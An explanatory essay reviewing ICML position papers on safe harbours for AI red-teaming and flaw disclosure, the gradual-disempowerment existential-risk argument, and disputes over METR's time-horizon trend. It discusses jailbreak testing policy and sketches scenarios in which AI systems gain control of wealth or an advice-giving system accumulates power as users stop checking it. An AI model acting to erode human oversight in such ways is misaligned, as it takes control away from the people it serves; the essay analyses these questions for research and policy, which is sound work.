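The evidence on lawsuits is similarly indirect. Companies had threatened or sued people who studied the security of ordinary software. The closest AI example was OpenAI's claim, in its defence against the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather evidence. But the newspaper was suing OpenAI, which put it in a rather different position from a graduate student testing a chatbot.

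### What companies would promise

The authors asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. One was a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The company would waive claims under two US laws, which prohibit unauthorised access to computers and breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid other people's private data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were.

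Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also try not to suspend these researchers' accounts. It could let universities or nonprofits decide who gets access, and hold them responsible for misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data. A company unwilling to share that decision could instead offer an appeal with published criteria, a deadline and preferably an independent reviewer.

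The paper proposed specific tasks for specific organisations two years before ICML added its call-to-action criterion, and included draft wording for companies to adopt. It also noted that a company can give up its own right to sue but can't protect anyone from prosecution, so a researcher who made an image model produce illegal material might still be committing a crime. To address this, the paper called for governments to issue guidance or pass laws.

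The abstract changed slightly between the preprint and the ICML version. The preprint's abstract proposed that companies commit to "indemnifying" safety research, which would normally mean covering researchers' losses if someone else sued them. Under the draft commitments, the company would only state publicly that the researcher had acted in good faith. The ICML abstract uses "protecting" instead, which matches the proposal better.

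### Could attackers use the protection?

An attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people do, and that anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because a fraudster gains little from a promise not to sue that lapses once the company discovers the fraud.

Judging good faith after the fact works less well for account suspensions. Suspending an account can stop someone before they do harm, but a later finding of bad faith can't take back instructions the model has already given. The paper therefore sketches a system in which researchers would register their affiliation, topic and timetable in advance. If the company's filters flagged an account, staff would compare its activity with the registration before deciding whether to suspend it.

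Even a fairly accurate check could let through many attackers, because researchers are probably a small minority of the people whose accounts get flagged. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to researchers. If the check clears every researcher and mistakenly clears 1% of the other 9,900 accounts, 99 people who are not researchers keep their accounts, almost as many as the researchers who do.

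Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model can do. Better testing justifies letting 99 people produce offensive jokes, but not giving 99 people real help with a biological weapon. The strongest remaining objection to the proposed safe harbour is that it covers everything a usage policy prohibits. A company could reasonably accept the proposal for hate speech and reject it for weapons.

Stricter checks can also exclude legitimate testers. The registration scheme checks whether the account holder belongs to a recognised research institution. The artist whom Midjourney suspended is the paper's main example of someone who deserved protection, but he might well have failed that check.

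In an appendix to the preprint, the authors acknowledged that their proposal needed "more robust engagement with counterarguments" and more empirical study of the trade-offs. ICML began requiring a section on alternative views the following year.

### From testing to reporting

The 2025 paper "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" has 34 authors, and dblp lists it as a spotlight poster, which ranks below an oral presentation. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise its case in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A flaw in one AI system often exists in similar systems. Researchers who find one may tell nobody, because they lack legal protection and don't know where to report it. Or they may tell only one developer, so other affected companies don't learn of it.

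The paper proposes that testers fill in a standard report identifying the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. Developers would offer legal protection, accept anonymous reports, and extend their bounties from security flaws to other kinds. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who needed it, including model developers, app makers and government agencies, and decide how long to wait before telling the public.

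The model for this proposal is software security, where companies routinely invite outsiders to look for faults. GitHub, for example, promises not to take legal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty rules, and exempts researchers from some of its site policies. Cohen and Sherrets argue in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that such programmes have worked for software and that a similar approach would help with AI.

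The comparison is imperfect, partly because AI flaws are often intermittent. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt 1.5% of the time. A developer who tries the prompt ten times has an 86% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.985¹⁰) and may dismiss the report. The paper therefore recommends that testers state how often the bad output appears.

A harder problem is that some AI flaws have no complete fix. A 90-day delay makes sense when a software company can use the time to write and distribute a patch. But a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may keep working on others, and a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Publishing the flaw after the delay would help attackers, while keeping it secret indefinitely would leave the public unwarned. Longpre and Appel recognise that flaws shared between systems make early disclosure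 riskier, and they would let the Center extend the delay, but an extension helps only if a fix eventually arrives. In the meantime the Center would hold a large collection of working attacks, and each organisation it alerted could leak them.

### What reviewers could check

Reviewers could check a lot in the 2024 paper without running an experiment. They could compare its table with the seven companies' policies, which are linked in an appendix. They could also look up the two US laws and ask where AI models differ from ordinary software.

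Reviewers could not check whether protection would make AI safer. That depends on how many more flaws researchers would find, how many of those flaws companies would fix, and how much extra misuse would get through. Before-and-after data would help. If one company widened its safe harbour and its competitors did not, researchers could compare the change in the number of serious flaws reported to each. Even then, reviewers would have to decide how many fixed flaws outweigh one successful attack.

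Double-blind review also kept reviewers from considering the 2025 paper's ties to the reporting platforms it recommends. Longpre and Appel recommend platforms such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Humane Intelligence, and people affiliated with each of them helped write the paper. Their experience is a good reason to take the proposal seriously, but some of their employers could gain business from it.

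### What companies and governments did next

The most direct effect came before the 2024 paper was public. The paper reports that OpenAI read an early draft and responded in late January 2024 by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The paper welcomes this but says it is still unclear which activities OpenAI would protect. The argument seems to have persuaded OpenAI, but the ICML track did not cause the change, since the conference was still six months away.

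The US government also used the paper. In July 2024, the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* as draft guidance for developers. The guidance recommends that developers promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or restrict their accounts, which are the paper's two main proposals, and cites the paper in an endnote to that recommendation. NIST might have recommended something similar anyway, since the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, had already called for legal protection for independent AI red teaming in December 2023.

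NIST cited the preprint, so the drafters did not need the conference version. They cited another ICML position paper, on the societal impact of open models, in its published form. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), kept the recommendation and added a safe harbour policy to the documents developers should produce. The guidance is voluntary. NIST invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025 in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

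The 2025 paper's clearest effect is at HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies. On 20 January 2026, it launched a safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's documentation lists the 2025 paper among the recommendations it follows. Cohen and Sherrets, who co-wrote the paper, work at HackerOne, so this is partly a case of authors carrying out their own proposal. Cohen also told CyberScoop that the safe harbour built on HackerOne's earlier one for security research and on a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security researchers.

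Under HackerOne's terms, a company can't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, which meets one of the 2024 paper's main demands. The company also can't withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour by default for new clients, but clients have to opt in to the AI version. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, the protection covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A shop that builds a customer-service bot on another developer's model presumably can't authorise attacks on the underlying model.

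Other steps resemble the proposals but have no documented link to them. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, welcomed a requirement for outside evaluation of some models in the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer could meet such a requirement by inviting evaluators it trusts, which would not help uninvited researchers. HackerOne had helped Anthropic run a bounty for AI flaws, but the 2025 paper can't have caused it, because Cohen and Sherrets were already citing the bounty when the paper came out.

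The Federation of American Scientists proposed that Congress pass a law creating a safe harbour for research on generative AI. It noted that leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to report flaws, but that few had done so almost a year later. An undated policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

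## An existential risk argument: gradual disempowerment

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues (2025), is the only paper in the 2025 count whose title concerns a catastrophe. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of a permanent loss on a similar scale. The paper argues that people could lose control of their civilisation through a long series of ordinary decisions, such as replacing employees with AI, without any AI trying to take over. Many other arguments about existential risk describe an AI system that suddenly seizes power.

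### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The argument starts from the reasons large institutions serve people now. People control them explicitly, through voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because institutions need people to function. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so if it treats them badly enough, it loses some of their money and labor, even if it never holds an election.

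Machines may become better or cheaper than people at work, decision-making, art and even companionship. Each institution would then have a reason to involve fewer people, and those that refused would be at a disadvantage against competitors. Suppose one firm employs people and spends $100 to make a product, while its rival runs on AI and spends $60. If the rival charges $80, the first firm must sell at a loss or lose its customers, even if its owners want to keep their staff. A government could require every firm in the country to employ people, but those firms would then face the same problem with competitors abroad.

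People can lose influence in this way while getting richer. Imagine that households account for 60 of every 100 units of spending. If AI makes the economy ten times larger and household spending doubles, households account for 120 units out of 1,000, or 12%. They can buy twice as much, but producers have much less reason to care what they want. The authors are therefore not reassured by the record of earlier technologies, which usually raised living standards but left economies dependent on people.

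Losses in one system then spread to others. According to the lay summary on ICML's page for the paper, companies that profit from replacing people use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. AI may also give that state more influence over what citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organise.

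| Step | Kind of claim | Support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states serve people because they depend on them | Empirical | Institutions have so far needed human work and cooperation | States that need little from their citizens but still serve them well |
| AI can replace people in almost all of these roles | Predictive | Machines are becoming competitive in a growing range of tasks | Very capable AI in wide use for years, with people keeping their share of income and decisions |
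| The pressure to serve people then weakens | Conceptual, if the first step is true | The example of a state funded by taxes on AI profits | Another motive, such as law or sympathy, that does the same job |
| Losses in one system spread to the others | Predictive | Companies can turn wealth into political and cultural influence | Job losses that lead voters to take back control |
| The result may be irreversible | Predictive | People would have lost the means they need to resist | A society that automates most work and later restores human control |

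A reader can check the third step by reasoning alone, but it depends on how strongly the first is stated. According to the lay summary, institutions have stayed in line with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". If that is right, automation removes the only reason they have done so, but if there are other reasons too, automation weakens the alignment and may still leave enough of it in place.

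Oil-rich states offer a partial test, since their governments can rely on oil revenue instead of their citizens' work. Many of them are autocracies, which fits the argument. Norway is a democracy, but it was one before it found oil and it still taxes wages, so it doesn't show that democracy would survive if the state no longer needed workers at all.

Some critics accept the argument about culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay that disputes other parts of the case, accepts that economic needs have limited how cultures can evolve. A culture that left its members unable to work could not support itself for long, but it could persist and spread once machines do the work.

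### From preprint to conference paper

*Gradual Disempowerment: Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development* appeared as a preprint on 28 January 2025, two days before ICML's deadline for full papers. ICML required titles to state a position, and the conference version was titled "Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment".

The new title sounds more certain than the abstract, in which the process "could lead to" an irreversible loss of influence. The title also states a danger, although ICML had asked for arguments about what should be done. The abstract's last sentence recommends technical research and governance to address the gradual erosion of human influence. It doesn't assign that work to anyone, which would have been a weakness under the call-to-action criterion that ICML added a year later.

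The conference version is 11 pages long in the proceedings. ICML's rules required the authors to answer an opposing view in the main text. The lay summary, which largely repeats the preprint's executive summary, addresses two opposing views. One is that technology has usually benefited people. The other is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. The authors reply that each system people might use to resist would be under pressure from the others.

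The lay summary also keeps the preprint's admission that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, though the authors offer some proposals for slowing it. The safe harbour proposal, by contrast, came with draft wording for companies to adopt. A reviewer could fairly have marked the paper down for lacking a solution, or accepted it for raising a problem they thought the field had overlooked.

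### Would owners stay in control?

Even if AI does all the work, people may still own the companies. A commenter on the authors' forum post, *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that shareholders today know little about how their companies operate but still receive most of the benefit. On this view, AI-run companies would keep paying their human owners, who could spend the money on whatever they valued. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that if AI systems do what they are told, power is likely to concentrate in a few people, and that there is little reason to expect all of humanity to lose it.

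That would still be terrible for most people, but it differs from the outcome in the paper's title and calls for different remedies, such as limits on how much AI one person or company may control. To support their conclusion, Kulveit and colleagues also need to explain why the owners would eventually lose control.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, answered with a historical comparison in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. He said the English monarchy and aristocracy began with most of the wealth and formal power but lost out to people with new sources of wealth. Legal ownership did not preserve their position once the economy had grown around them.

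The comparison shows that owners can lose power gradually, without a decisive defeat. However, the aristocrats lost it to other people, who could own property and sit in Parliament. AI systems could displace human owners in the same way only if they could control wealth themselves, either by law or because owners had stopped supervising them. Many aristocratic families also stayed rich, so their history is better evidence for a loss of influence than for a catastrophe.

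Most people own little capital, so they would need another source of income if AI took their jobs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the scenario as a flowchart in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Researchers could test this version of the scenario by tracking jobs and incomes, and a government could interrupt the process by paying everyone a basic income.

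Duvenaud doubts that such payments would preserve people's influence. If the government were their only source of income, he said, people could get ahead only by persuading it to give their group more, so many would become something like full-time activists. He also imagined governments or the public deciding that the resources needed to keep one human alive could support millions of more appealing simulated beings. The worry about dependence on the government applies to any society where few people can earn a living, but the one about simulated beings depends on much more, including technology that doesn't exist and a society that gives such beings moral weight.

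### Aligned AI, advice and law

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough. A company's AI might follow instructions to cut costs, and a government's AI might follow instructions to increase tax revenue, but together they could leave people with less income and less influence over the state.

A natural reply is that people could ask their own aligned systems for help. A president, for example, could ask, "Will this policy leave citizens without power in twenty years?" An honest and accurate answer could give the president a warning that no earlier government had. Powerful people already rely on advisers, so it would be odd for them never to ask such a question.

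The reply requires people to keep judging the advice they get. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines a system that can only talk and concludes that, as its user stops second-guessing it, the system gains the power to act. The system's own answers affect how quickly this happens. A developer's pre-release test could therefore show that no single answer can do much harm and still miss the danger that grows as the user comes to trust the system.

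This weakens the case for relying on advice, but less so if the adviser is aligned. An honest adviser could remind the president to get a second opinion, and a user who trusts good advice isn't necessarily worse off. An adviser that is reliable on everyday questions but subtly wrong about long-term ones is a harder case, because its everyday successes would lead users to trust its long-term advice, which makes those errors dangerous.

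*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether people and AI can keep benefiting from each other as AI becomes more capable. If AI remains a tool, the second party in the model is the people who control it rather than the AI itself, and the alignment variable, α, measures how much they care about everyone else. Keeping AI obedient therefore shifts the alignment problem from the AI to the people who control it.

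The same paper considers whether laws could protect people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes holding AI agents liable through human-owned companies called "A-corps", relies partly on legal protection. It argues that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

*How to Count AIs* treats political power as a safeguard against economic loss, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect economic loss to erode that power. In the mutualism model, legal institutions last as long as the cost they impose on AI stays large relative to what the AI can produce. A $1 billion fine would deter an AI-run business that stood to gain $100 million by breaking a rule, but not one that stood to gain $100 billion. A law written today might therefore stop working as AI becomes more productive, even if it is never repealed.

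The model also implies some possible remedies. If human productivity grew as fast as AI's capability, the degree of alignment required would stay some distance below perfect. Control over the chips and data centres that AI systems need to run could preserve people's leverage. These targets are more specific than a general call for governance, although a government that controls the chips could use them against its citizens.

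### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues leave out much of how societies respond to new technology and include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society heading for disaster without serious opposition, whereas he expects conflict, political movements and countermovements, and different paths in different countries.

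Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, which causes them to lose 5 points in politics, then 2.5 in culture, and so on, with each loss half as large as the one before. The losses level off at a total of 20 points. If each loss is instead 90% as large as the one before, the total is 100 points. If each is at least as large as the one before, the losses continue until no influence is left. Resistance makes each further loss smaller, so even partial resistance could stop the losses from continuing until no influence is left.

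Kulveit and colleagues do expect people to resist, using the state and cultural attitudes to protect their economic position, and they expect companies to push back with their growing wealth. This is a reason resistance might fail, but showing that it would fail requires evidence about which side is stronger. If large job losses in a country led to lasting restrictions on AI, that would support Jedlička, whereas companies repeatedly weakening such restrictions would support Kulveit and colleagues.

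Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they believe is coming. Even a sound bank fails if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to displace them might organise, vote or riot long before it can do so. He calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity".

He illustrates how much choice people have with an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The competition argument directly challenges this. If those who decline a technology lose their markets or their wars, humanity as a whole has a real choice but no single firm or country does. Agreements between competitors would restore that choice, so the dispute is partly about whether such agreements can last.

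If Jedlička's objection is right, a quiet, uninterrupted slide into disempowerment is less likely. The objection gives less reason to doubt a catastrophe of some kind, because he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause severe social disruption, in addition to any caused by the technology.

### Would the loss be permanent, and would it be a catastrophe?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost effective influence and have no realistic way to recover it. Heavy dependence on a system isn't enough, because people may still be able to change the system. Temporary delegation and limited interruptions of control don't qualify either.

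Suppose a city lets an AI system run its water supply. The city depends on the system but keeps its influence as long as engineers can still operate the pumps and the council can cancel the contract. Cancelling may no longer be practical if the engineers have retired, nobody has trained replacements and the council can't tell whether the system is working properly. Regular drills in which people take over would show which situation the city is in. The fifth step of the argument also needs a test that could count against it before it is too late, and these drills would provide one.

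The ability to switch AI systems off may not be enough to prevent permanent disempowerment. In 2025, GideonF explored other routes to it in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, written as part of a research programme with four of the position paper's authors as mentors. A reader of the post suggested looking for the boundary between stable human influence and runaway disempowerment, and how it depends on the number of AI agents and how much their alignment varies. Finding that boundary would be a good way to turn the position into research, because researchers would then study when losses stop spreading instead of whether they can spread.

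Other critics accept much of the mechanism but reject the word "existential". In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one reader calls gradual disempowerment a problem but not really an existential threat by itself. Another thinks human disempowerment would be acceptable if a better and smarter system took over, and would judge the outcome by that system's properties rather than by who holds power.

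The second disagreement is about values, so no experiment could resolve it. Someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves will regard permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe even if everyone lives comfortably, while someone who cares only about welfare will want to know how people would be treated. For people who care only about welfare, Kulveit and colleagues argue separately that human flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources, and that a civilisation that no longer answered to people might use those resources for something else. This could lead to extinction, but it is a further prediction that needs its own support.

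### What ICML's acceptance certifies

ICML accepted the paper as a poster, according to dblp. It was one of 49 posters among the 73 position papers, and the other 24 received the more prominent oral or spotlight status. ICML's 2025 policy was to publish the reviews of every accepted paper, but this paper's scores and reviewers' main objections remain unconfirmed.

The reviewers could judge whether the paper defined disempowerment clearly, whether each step of the argument followed from the last, and whether it answered opposing views well. They could also compare its historical claims with research by historians and economists. They had no way to check whether AI will replace people in almost every role, or whether losses of influence will reinforce each other faster than people can resist.

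Since ICML's reviewers did not have to agree with a position, they could recommend the paper while thinking its conclusion unlikely. A reviewer who gave each of the five steps an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones were would put the chance that all five are true at about 33% (0.8⁵). A reviewer who gave each step 60% would put it at about 8%. Both would find every step more likely than not but expect the outcome not to happen, at least by this route.

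An 8% chance of permanent disempowerment would still be an enormous risk, and the title claims only that humanity faces a risk. Someone could therefore agree with the title, expect a good future and want the field to discuss the paper. By accepting the paper, ICML judged the argument worth discussing but did not verify any of these probabilities. A government or laboratory that cited the paper as peer-reviewed proof that disempowerment is likely would be misusing it.

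Much of the discussion would probably have happened without ICML, because the preprint was already circulating. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* cites the conference version, but *How to Count AIs* cites the preprint as an unpublished manuscript, about eight months after ICML published the paper.

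## A dispute over data: whether AI capabilities grow exponentially

The gradual disempowerment argument assumes that AI will eventually be able to do almost all human work. How soon that might happen affects the urgency of this and many other safety arguments. Much of the public evidence comes from a graph by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. "Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", which ICML accepted in 2026, disputes the usual reading of this graph. It first appeared in February as a preprint titled *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026).

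### How METR measures progress

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI models attempt each task several times. A model's 50% time horizon is the length, in human working time, of tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

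To find the horizon *h*, METR fits the curve

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is 60 minutes, the model should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date. The points lie close to a straight line, which means the horizon has grown exponentially. In a January update, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

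The difference matters for planning safety work. A model's 12-hour horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach a working month of about 167 hours, which would take about two years at the slower rate and 11 months at the faster one. If progress levels off first, horizons may never get that long.

### The case for an S-shaped curve

A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, is almost exponential at first and roughly straight around its midpoint, then flattens as it nears a ceiling. METR had considered a sigmoid but put its midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

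They also proposed an explanation. Developers first improved models by using more data and computing power, and later trained them to reason through a problem in writing before answering. Ge and colleagues treat the horizon as a product of these two abilities:

*h* = γ₁ × *b* × (1 + γ₂ × *r*).

Here *b* is base ability, *r* is reasoning ability (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. If *b* and *r* are both sigmoids, improvements in reasoning can keep the horizon growing after base ability levels off. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

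Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows quickly and levels off after the last midpoint. The proof assumes that every ability has a ceiling and that no new ability appears, so it does not show that AI will level off. In the simplified model used for the proof, the percentage growth rate can only fall, whereas METR found faster doubling after 2024. Growth in the fitted model can speed up, because reasoning is added partway through.

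They compared five curves by their average squared error in predicting the horizons.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure tried to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | The horizons | 27 |
| Two abilities, both sigmoids | Success on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | The logarithms of the horizons | 340 |
| Two abilities, both flexible curves (splines) | Success on individual tasks | 512 |
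| Two abilities, both exponentials | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid has a built-in advantage here because it was the only curve fitted to minimise this error. Squared error also gives the longest horizons far more weight. Predicting 4 minutes for a model with a 2-minute horizon is off by a factor of two and adds 4 to the total, while predicting 190 minutes instead of 170 is off by only 12% and adds 400.

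The last row shows how much the fitting procedure matters. With γ₂ close to zero, the two-exponential model becomes a single exponential like METR's, so its best possible error is no higher than 340, but its reported error is more than eight times that. The table therefore can't establish that sigmoids describe progress better than exponentials. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with METR is unfair and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

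### Why early data fit both curves

Suppose a horizon starts at 4 minutes and doubles every seven months. The table compares this exponential, *E*, with two S-curves that at first grow at almost the same rate but have a ceiling *K*. Their formula is *E* × *K* / (*E* + *K*).

| Month | Exponential (minutes) | S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
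| 14 | 16 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| 28 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 42 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 56 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 70 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |

After 28 months, the three curves differ by at most 6%, although one S-curve's ceiling is ten times as high as the other's and the exponential has no ceiling. Even the 20% gap at month 42 would be hard to detect because measurements are imprecise. METR's January estimate for GPT-5, for example, was 214 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 117 to 480.

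On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results, METR says it doesn't fit a sigmoid partly because small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings when the data cover only the left side of the curve. METR adds that it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. This is its most direct answer to the argument by Ge and colleagues, though it doesn't name them.

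The 2025 data that Ge and colleagues used did not clearly show a slowdown either. METR had estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April, at 94 minutes. If that horizon had doubled every 196 days, it would have reached about 200 minutes by mid-November. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released then, scored 173 minutes, with an interval from 81 to 411, so the small shortfall was well within the uncertainty.

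An independent reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four growth patterns, including one that levels off, fitted the data equally well but gave different forecasts. This supports the preprint's more modest claim that a plateau is about as well supported as continued exponential growth. It does not support the title of the ICML version, which replaced the question in the preprint's title with a flat denial.

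### What later models showed

The single sigmoid had its midpoint in June 2025. METR had put the models released just before and after that date, o3 and Grok 4, at 94 and 109 minutes. Since a sigmoid's midpoint is at half its ceiling, the ceiling must have been around 200 minutes. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 above that, at 289 minutes, in December 2025, two months before the preprint, but the preprint's 15 models did not include it. The interval for that estimate was so wide (110 to 1,268 minutes) that this result alone could not refute the curve.

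Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with a horizon of 719 minutes. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion gives about 310 minutes, still less than half the new result. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* made fun of the prediction because the next model released after the analysis was far above the forecast curve.

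The result for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and the lower end is close to the adjusted ceiling. In a March note, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed cut it from 12 hours to 9, because fewer failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. The estimate depends so much on the shape of the curve that better performance can shorten it.

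In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January, the suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26.

These results count against the single sigmoid, but they don't settle whether the two-ability model correctly predicts a plateau. Extending METR's old trend from 173 minutes gives a horizon of about six and a half hours in July 2026, when the two-ability forecast was supposed to start departing from the exponential. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had apparently passed that level months earlier, so the exponential and two-ability forecasts were both too low. The graph stops at Mythos Preview, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of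 AI time horizons*. METR ran out of hard enough tasks just before the two forecasts were due to separate.

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how it treated certain runs. Other evidence covers the later period, though it measures different things:

- In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested candidate curves on data that it had not used to fit them. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.
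- In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check.
- Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to OpenAI's data on its own work. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's graph predicted.

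Epoch AI agrees with Ge and colleagues that reasoning drove the recent gains, but it found acceleration where they expected a plateau. Naam's evidence, which covers messier work, doesn't show a plateau either, only slower growth than was forecast.

### Exponential growth in what?

The ICML paper's title refers to "AI capabilities", but its analysis is about time horizons on software tasks. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. The apparent progress between models also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the horizon at 50% success roughly doubles, from 5.9 to 12 hours, but the horizon at 80% success rises only from 66 to 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data file in October 2026.

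Even for a single measure, equal steps on the graph may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially.

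*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that METR's steep curve and the nearly straight line of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, show essentially the same trend on different scales. If so, the question of whether "capabilities" grow exponentially has no single answer. Researchers can still ask when models will be able to do a particular month-long task, which is a more useful question for safety planning.

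### What reviewers could check

Reviewers of the gradual disempowerment paper could examine its reasoning but not test its forecast. This paper is easier to check because METR publishes its data and Ge and colleagues released their code. A reviewer could rerun the analysis in an afternoon with Opus 4.5 added and see how far the midpoint moved. They could also fit the sigmoid only to models released before 2025 and check how well it predicted later ones.

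The paper also gives dates, which makes it one of the few position papers with a testable forecast. But Ge and colleagues expect a plateau "unless significant breakthroughs happen", so if horizons keep growing, they could say that a breakthrough must have occurred. To prevent this, they would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough, such as a training method that no developer was using in February 2026.

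Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should either model the causes of progress in detail or assume that a poorly understood trend will continue for about as long as it already has. On that assumption, seven years of growth since 2019 would imply a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years (1 − 7/9). The estimate depends on the starting date. If the current trend began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, as Ge and colleagues' account suggests, the chance is about 50%.

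A more practical safeguard is preregistration, or recording a study's methods before seeing the results. Michelle Vaccaro's 2026 position paper, also on ICML's list, recommends it for experiments on AI agents. Forecasters could likewise commit to a curve, a measure of error and a rule for choosing models before the next few releases.

### Why it is a position paper

The paper looks like main-track research because it contains a theorem, a statistical model and a reanalysis of data. Its title also makes a factual claim, although ICML had asked for arguments about what should be done. The ICML abstract does end with a recommendation, absent from the preprint's abstract, for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts and better academic discussion. The chairs might have rejected the paper under a rule like the one NeurIPS introduced that year against papers better suited to another track.

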